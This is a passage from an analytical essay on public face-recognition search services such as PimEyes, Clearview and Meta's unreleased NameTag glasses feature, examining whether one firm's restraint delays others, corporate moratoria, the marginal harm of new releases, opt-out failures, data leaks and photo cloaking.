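The Russian company NTechLab preceded both companies in 2016, when it launched FindFace, a public service that compared a photograph with profiles on the social network VKontakte. NTechLab was a small start-up, but it had beaten Google's entry in an academic face recognition contest the year before. Its job was easier than PimEyes's because a single website supplied both the faces and the names. If a search of one country's social network counts, the gap after Google's refusal was about five years, not six. NTechLab later closed the public service to concentrate on governments and businesses, so the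 supply of public face search can also shrink.

FaceCheck.ID and Lenso.ai now also let the public search the web by face. Even so, there are very few well-known public services compared with the number of developers in NIST's test. The difficulty of collecting a gallery could explain the difference, but so could law, reputation or a lack of interest. An airport supplier with a good model and rich government customers has little reason to start a website that would embarrass it. The difference therefore doesn't show that nearly a hundred developers tried to collect a gallery and failed.

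### The Harvard glasses

In 2024, Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio linked Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes in a system they called I-XRAY. It gave the wearer a stranger's name and often a home address and phone number. In Henkel and Kremer's *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, a profile in the Harvard Crimson, Ardayfio walks up to a stranger at a subway station, greets her by name and suggests that they met through a local charity. She smiles and gets up to shake hands.

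The glasses, which anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, streamed video to Instagram. Their program watched the stream, picked out faces and sent them to PimEyes. A language model read the pages PimEyes found and worked out who the person was. The program then looked up the name in public databases and sent the results to the wearer's phone.

The students wrote the code in four days, then spent a month deciding whether to show anyone. They published a video, which had more than 20 million views within weeks, and a guide to how people can remove themselves from services like PimEyes. They did not release the code. Ardayfio argued that the people who learned about the danger outnumbered the likely abusers by several orders of magnitude.

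404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* said the students had built what big technology companies refused to release. That is true of the finished glasses, but Meta made the hardware, and the students did not build the difficult part, the face search tool. They used PimEyes for that, so they had no gallery and didn't need a recognition model of their own.

I-XRAY is therefore good evidence that the parts are easy to combine, but not that two students could replace PimEyes. The students advised worried viewers to opt out of the search services, which makes sense only because the glasses relied on those services to find people. They conceded that other services without an opt-out could appear.

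Restraint has far more effect when it comes from a developer that owns a gallery of faces than from one that rents access to it. Withholding code that took four days to write can't have delayed other programmers much, since anyone with similar skills who saw the video could write their own. If PimEyes had refused automated searches, the students would have had to find another supplier or collect billions of faces themselves.

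### When a training set disappears

A developer that regrets publishing training data can stop distributing it. Microsoft did this with MS-Celeb-1M in June 2019. The collection was supposed to contain celebrities, but it also included people who had to be visible online for their work. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had closed the site "because the research challenge is over".

The data stayed in use. Dulhanty and Wong report that by then Imperial College London had a cleaned version, which one of its research groups offered as training data for a 2019 contest, along with trained models. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that researchers also built new collections from the data to test whether face recognition treats racial groups equally. During the pandemic, others added masks to the faces in withdrawn collections, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume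 6, February 2022)*. In 2026, Dai and colleagues were still using models trained on a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M.

Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied this problem in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), which drew on about 1,000 research papers. According to the summary of their findings in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), withdrawn collections remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in altered versions, and researchers used them in hundreds of papers months after the withdrawal. The University of Washington has also stopped distributing MegaFace, a collection of several million Flickr photographs it had assembled for the contest in which NTechLab beat Google. Companies that had already trained on MegaFace did not have to give anything back.

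A withdrawn collection can even help produce a bigger one. WebFace260M started from the list of names in MS-Celeb-1M. Dai and colleagues found that about 89% of the people in a cleaned descendant of MS-Celeb-1M were also in WebFace42M, the cleaned portion of WebFace260M.

WebFace42M has since disappeared too. It was the largest clean training set researchers could get, with 42 million pictures of 2 million people. Dai and colleagues downloaded it from the official site in December 2024. By June 2025 the download page was failing, and the address now leads to a page for unused web domains. Dai and colleagues know of no formal withdrawal.

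This loss might matter more than Microsoft's decision, because no public collection of similar size has obviously replaced it. WebFace's makers reported that, at a false match rate of one in 100,000, a model trained on WebFace42M missed 3% of matches, while one trained on a descendant of MS-Celeb-1M missed 10%. A newcomer without a copy may have to accept a worse model or collect new data. But a newcomer who only wants to run a search can download a free model that InsightFace still offers, which was trained on part of the WebFace collection.

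Withdrawing a training set seems to slow down people who want to improve the technology but do little about those who want to use it. Withdrawing a gallery, however, can cut off users. PimEyes sells searches of its gallery rather than copies, so if it closed, its customers would have only the results they had saved.

### What would settle it

The main uncertainty is whether the developers without a gallery can't build one or don't want to. If they can't, a company like PimEyes has a lot of influence over what the public can do. If they don't want to, they could enter once the business looked attractive enough, so the effective number of developers is closer to a hundred than to five.

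Clearview's early budget is useful evidence, but it comes from a time when few websites expected this kind of scraping. A direct test would be to pay a small, competent team to plan a new gallery and build part of it with photographs of people who agreed to take part. If a few engineers could now collect a billion faces within a year for $1 million, the pessimists would be largely right that one company's refusal causes little delay. If it took $50 million and five years, a refusal by one of the few companies with a gallery could matter for a long time.

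It would also help to know how many existing services are independent. Researchers could put new photographs of volunteers on web pages that nobody else links to, record which programs copied them, and then search for the volunteers on each service. If three services found a photograph that only one program had copied, they would probably share a supplier, and they would count as one developer in the formula.

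PimEyes's decision to block 27 countries is a natural experiment. If local services of similar quality appeared in those countries within a year or two, that would be strong evidence that others can replace a gallery quickly. A blocked country with many programmers and no earlier service of its own would be a much better test than Russia, which had FindFace before PimEyes existed.

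## Whether one firm's release makes others follow

More than a hundred developers have built a face recognition model, but only a handful sell face search to the public. Some of the others may be waiting for a competitor to take the first risk. If so, one firm's refusal to release has value beyond the delay it causes, because it also keeps rivals from following.

Suppose, in the constant-rate model, that a firm with a finished face search tool has four rivals, each releasing its own at a rate of 0.05 a year. If the rivals ignore what others do, an average of 0.9 of them will release within five years, whatever the firm decides. Suppose instead that the first release by any firm triples the rate for the remaining rivals. An average of 2.1 rivals then release within five years if the firm releases today, compared with 1.3 if it holds back. Holding back therefore prevents an average of 0.8 rival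 releases over that period, in addition to the firm's own.

A first release could also cause a scandal that frightens rivals. If that halves their release rates, an average of 0.5 rivals release after the firm does, compared with 0.8 if it holds back. The numbers are invented, but the effect of holding back depends on whether a release attracts rivals or deters them. Events since January 2020, when The New York Times exposed Clearview, give some evidence of which happens.

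### How a release could spread

The simplest mechanism is lost sales. A firm that holds back loses customers to a firm that has released a product, and eventually releases one too. This works only if both firms want the same customers. A police force that subscribes to Clearview might otherwise have bought from Amazon, but someone who pays for PimEyes doesn't stop using Google or Facebook.

A release can also break a taboo, so later releases do less damage to a company's reputation. The first company to sell face search gets most of the headlines and lawsuits, and the next may get fewer. A firm could follow for this reason even if it had lost no customers. Facebook's reluctance in 2017 to be the first to release such a tool suggests it thought this way.

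Proof of demand probably matters more to start-ups than to large companies. Before PimEyes, an investor could reasonably doubt that enough people would pay to search for faces. Google or Facebook could have measured demand with a survey or a small trial.

The fourth mechanism is that one firm's release gives others an excuse. Executives who already want to launch a similar product can tell staff, journalists and regulators that they are adding nothing new. This makes their product easier to defend, but no more profitable. So a company's mention of existing products is only weak evidence that those products caused its decision to launch.

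### The police moratoria of 2020

If the threat of losing sales to a rival makes firms follow its release, the effect should have been strongest in police work. Clearview was selling to police forces, and Amazon aimed Rekognition, a cloud service that compares faces, partly at the same customers. IBM and Microsoft also had face recognition software. Yet in June 2020, about five months after Clearview's exposure, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft all pulled back within four days. Americans were protesting against police brutality at the time, after an officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in Minnesota.

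IBM moved first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology.

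Amazon followed two days later with a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition. The company said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Amazon made an exception for organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children.

The next day, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". The company had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

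| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering, developing and researching general-purpose face recognition | In 2023 it agreed to build a face matching system for British police and immigration officers |
| Amazon | To bar police from using its face recognition for one year | It extended the ban in 2021, and its terms still included one in May 2026 |
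| Microsoft | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments until there is a national law | Its ban was still in force in July 2025 |

IBM's promise was the broadest and the first to weaken. The system in IBM's £54.7 million British contract will compare a photograph with a database of many people. Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that in September 2020 IBM itself had called this the type of face recognition most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM replied that the system can't take in video, so it isn't suited to picking faces out of a crowd, and that the company still doesn't offer general-purpose face recognition.

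That defence relies heavily on the words "general purpose". TechSpot found that the blog post containing IBM's letter to Congress had disappeared from the company's website in early 2022. The British government's award notice, the Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023), lists a deadline of 25 May 2022, less than two years after the letter. The timing suggests that IBM removed the post because of the contract, although it may have had another reason. Either way, IBM seems to have returned for a government contract, and there is no sign that a competitor's release forced it to.

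Amazon's ban has lasted, but it is narrow. Amazon extended it in May 2021 without giving a reason, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). The current service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use it in criminal investigations, such as requiring a trained person to make any decision that affects someone's civil liberties. The ban therefore appears to allow use by agencies that aren't police departments.

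The FBI may be one example. FedScoop reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department had disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would tell FedScoop whether the project involved face recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach of the ban.

Microsoft tightened its limits on face recognition over time. It tells customers that American police departments may not use its face recognition service, and that anyone else must apply and state the intended use. It introduced the application process in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft also turned down a Californian police department that wanted live face recognition on body and dashboard cameras. In May 2024 it barred police everywhere from using its Azure OpenAI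 service for live face recognition on such cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

The order of events in June 2020 suggests restraint can spread from one firm to another. City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised IBM and Amazon when he announced Microsoft's refusal, and said it was important to see what IBM had done. Smith had been asking for a law for two years without making such a promise. But all three companies faced the same protests that week, so each might have acted without the others' example.

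Smith also raised the pessimist's worry that the country would not necessarily benefit if every responsible company left the market to firms with fewer scruples. He said Congress therefore had to act too. Congress passed no such law, and police kept buying from Clearview and others, so the moratoria did little to keep face recognition from the police. But Clearview's success did not force Amazon or Microsoft to follow. Amazon's ban has lasted about six years and Microsoft's at least five, while Clearview's gallery grew about twentyfold. Police sales, though, were probably never more than a tiny part of either company's revenue.

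### Facebook deletes its faceprints

In November 2021, Facebook shut down the system that recognised users in photographs and said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system*). More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the feature, according to AP's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete more than 1 billion faces*, so it was popular, or at least widely accepted.

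When Facebook shut down its face recognition feature, PimEyes had been open for about four years and Clearview had been famous for almost two. This is the opposite of what we would expect if releases by small companies made large ones follow. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. The company had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit by Illinois users over the feature. Bernoff adds in *Facebook is purging face recognition. Here’s why I don’t trust them* that Facebook badly needed good publicity after a series of damaging leaks.

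The deletion was easier to reverse than it sounds. Facebook kept its users' photographs, and the scholar Kate Crawford, whom Tsai (2021) quotes in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition*, noted that it was also keeping DeepFace, its recognition model. If one processor can turn 1,000 faces a second into embeddings, it can produce a billion in less than 12 days. Facebook could therefore rebuild the feature and the gallery of embeddings behind it whenever it judged that the public and the courts would allow it.

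### The forecast of 2023

In October 2023, Allyn reported for NPR that most people who follow Silicon Valley thought the large companies would eventually release face search to the public. Unnamed analysts told Allyn that these companies would probably have to do so to stay competitive. The article compares face search to chatbots, which large companies had built but kept in their laboratories until a smaller company, OpenAI, released ChatGPT.

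The comparison fits the beginning well, since in both cases large companies had a working system and worried about releasing it, and a smaller company released one first. Google then opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. But no large American technology company has opened a face search service to the public, more than three years after the forecast and nearly seven after Clearview was exposed.

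The main difference is probably that ChatGPT threatened Google's core business, because people could ask it questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. PimEyes doesn't threaten anything that Google or Meta sells. If Meta launched a rival and won a million subscribers at $30 a month, it would bring in $360 million a year, or about 0.2% of the company's 2024 revenue of roughly $165 billion. Meta has agreed to pay $2.05 billion to settle two cases about recognising faces in its users' photographs, one with Illinois users and one with Texas. The subscription revenue would take nearly six years to cover those settlements, before any other costs.

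The two products also affect different people. Chatbot users choose to use the product and get most of the benefit, whereas the people searched for in a face search usually haven't agreed to it. A face search service therefore creates more opponents as it grows.

So far, the claim that large companies would have no choice but to follow looks wrong. The forecast had no deadline, though, so it could still come true, and a face search service with hundreds of millions of users would put far more pressure on Google than PimEyes does. Allyn's other prediction, that more services would copy PimEyes, has been somewhat more accurate, since FaceCheck.ID and Lenso.ai now compete with it. Proof of demand would have roughly that effect, but nobody has shown that PimEyes's sales persuaded the founders of those services.

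### Meta's plan for NameTag

Meta has come closer to following than any other large company, with NameTag, a face recognition feature it developed for its camera glasses. It had considered face recognition for the first Ray-Ban model, released in 2021, but reportedly left it out because of technical problems and ethical concerns. It returned to the idea in early 2025.

A May 2025 memo obtained by The New York Times laid out Meta's plan to offer the feature first at a conference for blind people and then release it to everyone. "We will launch during a dynamic political environment," the memo said, because the civil society groups most likely to attack the company would be busy with other things. Wareable's *Meta internally testing 'Name Tag' facial recognition for smart glasses* reports that the memo also acknowledged the risk of a privacy backlash. The launch at the conference never happened.

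The memo is the best direct evidence of what worried Meta. In it, the company planned the launch around its critics, and the published passages don't mention a competitor about to launch first.

The Times reported the plan in February 2026. Meta responded that it often heard of interest in this type of feature, that "some products already exist in the market", and that it was still thinking through its options. This matches the excuse mechanism almost word for word. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wanted NameTag to set Meta's glasses apart from other companies' and to make their AI assistant more useful, as MacRumors recounts. Wanting to get ahead of rivals is also a competitive reason to release, but it differs from the one in the 2023 forecast and applies even if nobody else has released anything.

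Meta planned to limit whom the glasses could name. One option was to recognise only people the wearer already knew through a Meta service. This would help wearers who forget names. Another option was to include strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram, so a wearer could identify a great many people on any train.

### The code in the app

On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had already put much of the system on customers' phones, in the companion app for its glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and the core parts of the system had been in it since January. In April, Meta was still saying that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before introducing any face recognition.

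The feature was switched off, but the code showed how it would work. One model found faces in the picture from the glasses, another cropped them, and a third turned each one into a faceprint. The app would then compare the faceprint with a gallery stored on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. It would save unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". A version from May called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met". Two outside security researchers examined the app and reproduced the main findings.

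Nobody outside Meta knows whose faces the gallery would have held, but storing it on the phone suits a gallery of the wearer's acquaintances better than one of all Instagram users. At about 2 kilobytes per faceprint, 5,000 acquaintances would take up 10 megabytes, which a phone can store easily, while 10 million Instagram users would need about 20 gigabytes. But Meta's faceprints may be smaller, and the app could receive gallery updates from Meta, which might have sent only the faces of people likely to be nearby.

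Meta also tested software from Rank One, a supplier to the American military and police. Meta's licence covered up to 10 million faceprints, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*. Meta has had good face recognition of its own since 2014, so it is unclear why it wanted the licence, and the company would not explain. The 10 million limit may be a standard size for such licences.

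The day after the first report, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition code. Only fragments remained, such as a menu label and a dead link to a recognised person's profile. WIRED reported that Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, had dismissed the first report and declined to explain the design, saying "the feature does not exist". Stone later called the feature exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

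Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credit public outcry with getting Meta to remove the code. They aren't neutral, since they work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns on the issue, and Quintin was one of the researchers who checked WIRED's findings. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, notes that Meta denied the timing had anything to do with the report. Companies often schedule app updates in advance, but the code had been in the app for about five months and disappeared within a day of becoming news, so a coincidence seems very unlikely.

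In September 2026, a group of parents and children in California and Illinois sued Meta, alleging that it used their Facebook and Instagram photographs without permission to develop NameTag, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). Meta called the suit meritless and said it was not building a "universal" database of faces. It also said that nothing had reached consumers and that it had made no final decision about NameTag.

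The feature was still unreleased in early December. By then, Belgium, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Spain had asked for a common European approach to smart glasses, and a senior EU official had warned that some biometric features could be illegal, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*.

### What other makers of glasses did

Other makers' announcements suggest that rivalry is not pushing this market towards face recognition. If it were, these makers should have been preparing their own versions once Meta's plan became public in February 2026.

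In November 2026, Google began taking orders for glasses it developed with Samsung and two eyewear brands. Its rules for apps on the glasses prohibit face recognition and the identification of bystanders. The wearer's phone also obscures the faces in pictures before Google's own assistant, Gemini, receives them. The app rules go further than Google's decision in 2011 because they forbid other developers to do what Google then declined to do itself.

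It is less clear whether Google can enforce the rule. Other developers' apps can request camera access, and Google's documentation describes no technical barrier to stop them from analysing faces, according to Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*. An app could break the rule by sending pictures to an outside face search service, as the Harvard students' system did.

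Apple has reportedly delayed its glasses until 2027 because of privacy fears (Hall, 2026, *Apple delays smart glasses over privacy fears, launch expected in 2027*). Qualcomm, which makes chips for many companies' glasses, told The Indian Express that its system detects faces so that a device can blur them, but does not recognise them (*Good to have camera on glasses, but must address privacy concerns*). RayNeo has shown a pair with no camera, which TechRadar's *RayNeo iO might finally get camera-less smart glasses right* describes as a big gain for privacy. Meta itself launched camera-free glasses in September. Neither Snap nor Xiaomi appears to have announced a feature that names strangers.

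These companies are still competing, but partly for trust. Wetherspoon, one of Britain's biggest pub chains, has restricted the use of Meta's glasses on its premises, according to The Business Times' *From smart glasses to AI pins*. A customer choosing between two similar pairs may prefer the one that pubs will let them wear. As long as customers have that preference, a maker can gain sales by refusing face recognition, and Google can look better than Meta, which is interested in it.

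This could change quickly if Meta launched NameTag and people liked it. Nothing since 2020 has tested that case. PimEyes and Clearview are small companies that took almost no business from Google, Amazon or Meta, so the large companies' decision not to follow them is weak evidence of how Apple and Google would respond to a popular feature on their main competitor's glasses. I think the pressure to follow Meta would be much stronger, because the products are direct substitutes and many buyers would want help naming an acquaintance at a party.

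### Telling the explanations apart

There are at least four possible reasons why Meta built NameTag but did not ship it. Perhaps no rival has pressured the company to release it. Meta may fear the public reaction or the courts, or the feature may not work well enough yet.

Public reaction is the best-supported explanation. It explains the timing of the 2020 moratoria and of the code's removal in June 2026, and the memo shows Meta planning for it. The effect of legal exposure is hard to separate from that of public reaction, since scandals lead to lawsuits, which bring more publicity. The Illinois settlement probably influenced the 2021 shutdown. But the law alone doesn't easily explain why Meta hasn't launched NameTag anywhere, because it could have started in American states with weaker biometric laws.

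Face recognition may not suit glasses well. Glasses take quick pictures of people who are moving or looking away, and a wearer who greets someone by the wrong name will soon stop trusting the feature. But Meta had put three models and parts of an interface into a live app, and one outside researcher thought the feature looked nearly ready.

Each explanation predicts something different about what happens next.

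| If the main reason is | Then Meta should launch | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of pressure from rivals | Soon after another large maker does | Internal documents that discuss lost sales |
| Public reaction | When its critics are weak or busy | Less anger at the second company to launch than at the first |
| Legal exposure | First in places with weak biometric laws | A different gallery or consent process in each country |
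| Product fit | When tests show few wrong names | A long trial with acquaintances or blind users |

The lawsuit filed in September may produce some of this evidence, because the plaintiffs can ask for internal documents if the case goes ahead. Emails from the week of 4 June would be especially useful, since they could show whether Meta had scheduled the removal before WIRED asked its questions. If it had, the removal would no longer be one of the best examples of a firm responding to public reaction.

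An experiment could test whether one company's release weakens the taboo for others, without waiting for a launch. Researchers could show volunteers a news story in which Meta adds face recognition to its glasses. A randomly chosen half would read a version mentioning that Apple already sells glasses with the same feature. If those readers were much less angry, a first release would reduce the backlash against the next company. Repeating the test with PimEyes in place of Apple would show whether a small company's release has the same effect as a famous one's.

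The most informative event would be for Meta to launch face recognition while Google's ban is still in place. If Google then dropped the ban within a year, with the law and public opinion much as before, that would be strong evidence that one large firm's release makes others follow. If Google kept the ban and its glasses sold well, the case for competitive pressure would be much weaker.

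## How much each further release adds to the harm

Launching face recognition on Meta's glasses now could add to the harm, even though PimEyes has been open to the public for about nine years. A stalker wouldn't need Meta's tool to find someone, but the tool could find people whom PimEyes misses, or attract users who would never have visited the site.

The marginal harm of a release is the harm people suffer with it, minus the harm they would have suffered from the existing tools alone. If H(n) is the total harm with n tools available, the nth tool adds

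H(n) − H(n − 1).

The harm added by each further release shrinks quickly when the tools do much the same thing. Suppose each service can find 60% of adults, and whether one service finds a person is independent of whether the others do. One service finds 60%, two together find 84% and three find 94%, so the second adds 24 points and the third adds 10. Services that copy the same websites miss many of the same people, so the second would add even less. A second service that covered a social network missing from the first could add much more.

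### Five dimensions of harm

A new tool can differ from existing ones in price, speed, coverage, concealment and number of users. The table compares PimEyes with glasses that name the people in view, a feature no large company has released.

| Dimension | PimEyes | Glasses that name people |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About €33 a month | Possibly nothing beyond the price of the glasses |
| Speed | Seconds to search, longer to take a photograph and read the links | A glance |
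| Coverage | Billions of faces, but not social media | Anything from the wearer's friends to a whole social network |
| Concealment | Hides the search, but not the taking of the photograph | Could hide both |
| Number of users | About 118,000 searches a day in 2023 | Millions of people already own suitable glasses |

Face searches already cost so little that the price can't fall much further. The Netzpolitik article *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces") reports that German customers pay PimEyes €32.90 a month to search for up to 75 faces a day. A customer who uses the full allowance pays about 1.5 euro cents a search, compared with about 4 US cents in 2023, when a similar price bought 25 searches a day. A cheaper rival would save a determined stalker very little, though a free one might attract people who are just curious.

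Faster searching wouldn't add much harm either, because PimEyes already promises results in under five seconds. The slow parts are getting a photograph and working out who the person is from the links the search returns. Glasses with cameras could speed up the first, and an AI agent could speed up the second.

Face-search coverage can grow without a new supplier. PimEyes covered about 2.1 billion faces in 2022 and nearly 3 billion a year later, and Biometric Update has reported on a new PimEyes tool for searching faces in videos. An upgrade to an existing service can therefore do more harm than the launch of a weak competitor.

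### The reach of glasses

Tom's Guide's *What was missing from Meta Connect 2026?* (2026) reports that EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, sold 7 million pairs in 2025, up from 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined. The research firm Counterpoint found that shipments of smart glasses in the first half of 2026 were up 263% on a year earlier, with Meta accounting for 94%. IDC, another research firm, forecasts growth of only 35% for all of 2026, to 13 million pairs, and 25 million pairs by 2030. The two firms presumably count different products, but the market is already large either way.

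Some owners of Meta's glasses have used them to film people covertly. Tom's Guide describes dozens of reports in 2026 of wearers recording and harassing people, many of them women, with the videos appearing on Instagram and other platforms. Researchers at the University of Sydney found that Instagram influencers regularly used the glasses in this way. Some people charged to disable the light that shows when the glasses are recording.

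Meta has since changed the software so the camera won't record if someone blocks or disables the light. Mark Zuckerberg said the company had shut down less than 0.1% of its glasses over tampering, which Tom's Guide takes to mean several thousand pairs.

These reports are evidence that some people will secretly film strangers when the equipment makes it easy. The glasses in the reports recorded people but did not name them. To identify a stranger afterwards, the wearer could upload a frame from the video to PimEyes, as the Harvard students' system did automatically.

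Built-in naming would remove that step for everyone who owns the glasses. If the owners of one in a hundred of the 9 million pairs sold by the end of 2025 each used them to name ten people a day, they would run 900,000 searches a day, nearly eight times the 118,000 that Malwarebytes reported for PimEyes in October 2023.

The harm would depend heavily on whose faces were in the gallery. If it held only people the wearer already knew, those 900,000 searches might identify no strangers. If it held everyone with a public Instagram account, the glasses would cover much of what PimEyes leaves out.

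The first public face recognition tool probably did most of the damage to people who had a determined stalker and pictures on the open web. A later release on popular glasses could harm ordinary train passengers far more than the first tool did.

### How much misuse there is

Good evidence shows that people misuse public face search, but very little shows how often. The privacy group Big Brother Watch complained to Britain's data protection regulator in 2022 that PimEyes facilitates stalking, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes accused of “surveillance and stalking on a scale previously unimaginable”* (2022). The complaint is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how many victims there are.

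The TikTok videos that identify strangers are direct evidence, since anyone can watch them. TikTok bans posts containing personal information that could lead to stalking, but Allyn found that the video about the cameraman at the Taylor Swift concert was still up. However, a video with ten million views may identify only one person, and people who search for someone in order to stalk them have no reason to post the result.

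PimEyes itself has reported few cases of misuse. Its chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Allyn that the site's detection tools had intercepted only a few hundred, such as stalking or searching for children. He also said the company had deleted 200 accounts for inappropriate searches for minors, according to IAPP's *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches* (2023).

PimEyes handles 118,000 searches a day, or about 43 million a year. If 1% were abusive, that would be 1,180 abusive searches a day, more than the few hundred cases the company reported in total. Abuse could be extremely rare, but it seems much more likely that the company misses nearly all of it, because the software can't distinguish a stalker from a worried friend.

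A test of PimEyes's filter for children's faces supports this. The New York Times uploaded a childhood picture of Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen, according to Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*. PimEyes blocked the search for the twin who faced the camera but allowed the search for her sister, who was in profile. Blocking stalkers is harder still, because software can look for a child's features in a picture but not for the searcher's intentions.

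British police have used PimEyes more than 2,000 times, according to a headline in Biometric Update. Some of those uses may have been tests, and many may have served a good purpose, but officers were presumably searching mostly for other people. They may therefore have broken the site's rule against doing so more often than the company's detection tools caught anyone misusing the site.

Complaints are an even weaker guide. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* reports that Germany's AI regulator had received just one about PimEyes. But Germany appointed the regulator only in the summer of 2026, and most people never learn that someone has searched for their face.

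### Opting out again and again

Even if a second service finds nobody new, it can undo the precautions people took against the first. Someone who has removed their pictures from PimEyes becomes easy to find again when a competitor opens. For that person, the second service does nearly as much harm as the first.

The software engineer Cher Scarlett discovered through PimEyes that explicit pictures of her were online without her consent. The company offered plans costing $89.99 to $299.99 a month to keep pictures out of its public results, according to TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns*. Scarlett bought the most expensive plan, which PimEyes later refunded. She also used the free opt-out, and the company emailed her that it had removed the potential results containing her face. About a month later, journalists found that her explicit pictures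 were still coming up.

TRT World explains that PimEyes's opt-out covers only pictures the site has already indexed, so people have to keep applying as it finds new ones. To block future pictures automatically, a service would have to keep a record of the person's face, which conflicts with their wish to be forgotten.

With each new face search service, people who want to be excluded have to opt out again. In March 2026 a Singapore company launched another public face search site with its own opt-out options (*Eyematch.ai Launches Facial Recognition Search Platform*, 2026). People can use those options only if they know the site exists.

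Nobody seems to have measured how well people manage to opt out of several face search services, but *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) studied a similar problem. It tested companies that remove customers' personal information from data brokers, which are businesses that sell such information. The researchers surveyed ten removal services and the 2,024 brokers they covered. On average, only about 21% of the brokers covered by either of two services were covered by both.

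The researchers then recruited 71 people to try four of the services. Only 41.1% of the records the services found belonged to the user, and the services got brokers to delete only 48.2% of records. If each opt-out from a face search site had the same 48% chance of working, independently of the others, a person would have an 11% chance of disappearing from all three of three sites and a 3% chance of disappearing from all five of five. Face search opt-outs may well work better than that, but even with a 90% success rate, the chance of disappearing from all five would be 59%.

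### More stores of faces

Every new service also creates another collection of faces that could leak. ClarityCheck, a people-search company registered in the US, lets users upload a photograph to identify the person in it. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found that 9,042,977 of its image files were open to anyone with the right web address, according to Biometric Update's *ClarityCheck’s exposed biometric databases present major identity theft, fraud risk*. Many of the files were in folders named "faces" and "profiles", and some were pictures of children.

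ClarityCheck disputed that the files were publicly exposed, saying that search engines did not list the address. But Fowler had found the address in the code of the company's website, and the files had no password. According to Arntz (2026), *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, the company did not restrict access until WIRED contacted it in July 2026, despite Fowler's earlier warnings.

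The nine million files may show fewer than nine million people, because ClarityCheck said the collection included duplicates and cropped or resized copies, according to Adlam's *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed*. There is no public evidence that anyone stole the pictures. Fowler could not tell whether others had downloaded them, according to The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*.

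ClarityCheck says it does not use face recognition, but the incident is still relevant because a face search service can store its users' uploads in the same way. Arntz explains that an ordinary image search looks for similar pictures, while face recognition compares facial features. Many of the people pictured had probably never used ClarityCheck. According to 9to5Mac, Fowler doubted that users had permission for their uploads, since people rarely need to identify themselves or someone they already know.

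The company had said it kept uploads for 14 days, but some of the files were older. A separate fault let anyone who put a name into certain ClarityCheck URLs see possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Reporters have not linked those details to the exposed photographs, but a service that stored both together could leak a person's face with their home address.

Whether more services make leaks worse depends on which data is stored. If ten services divide the same customers between them, they will have more leaks than one service would, but each leak will expose about a tenth as many uploads. Every service needs its own large gallery, though, so each new service adds another one that could leak. If each gallery has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten leaks is 18%.

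A leaked gallery would be particularly harmful because the company could not take it back. Anyone who copied the faceprints and links, and had the model that produced them, could run a private search service with no opt-out.

### Cloaks

Instead of asking companies to remove pictures, people can alter their photographs before posting them. A cloak is a slight change to the pixels that is meant to stop face recognition software from matching the picture to its subject. If x is the photograph, δ is the change and f is the network that turns a face into an embedding, the cloaking program looks for a δ that minimises

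cos(f(x + δ), f(x)),

while keeping the change to each pixel small. A lower cosine means less resemblance, and below the recogniser's threshold the two pictures no longer match.

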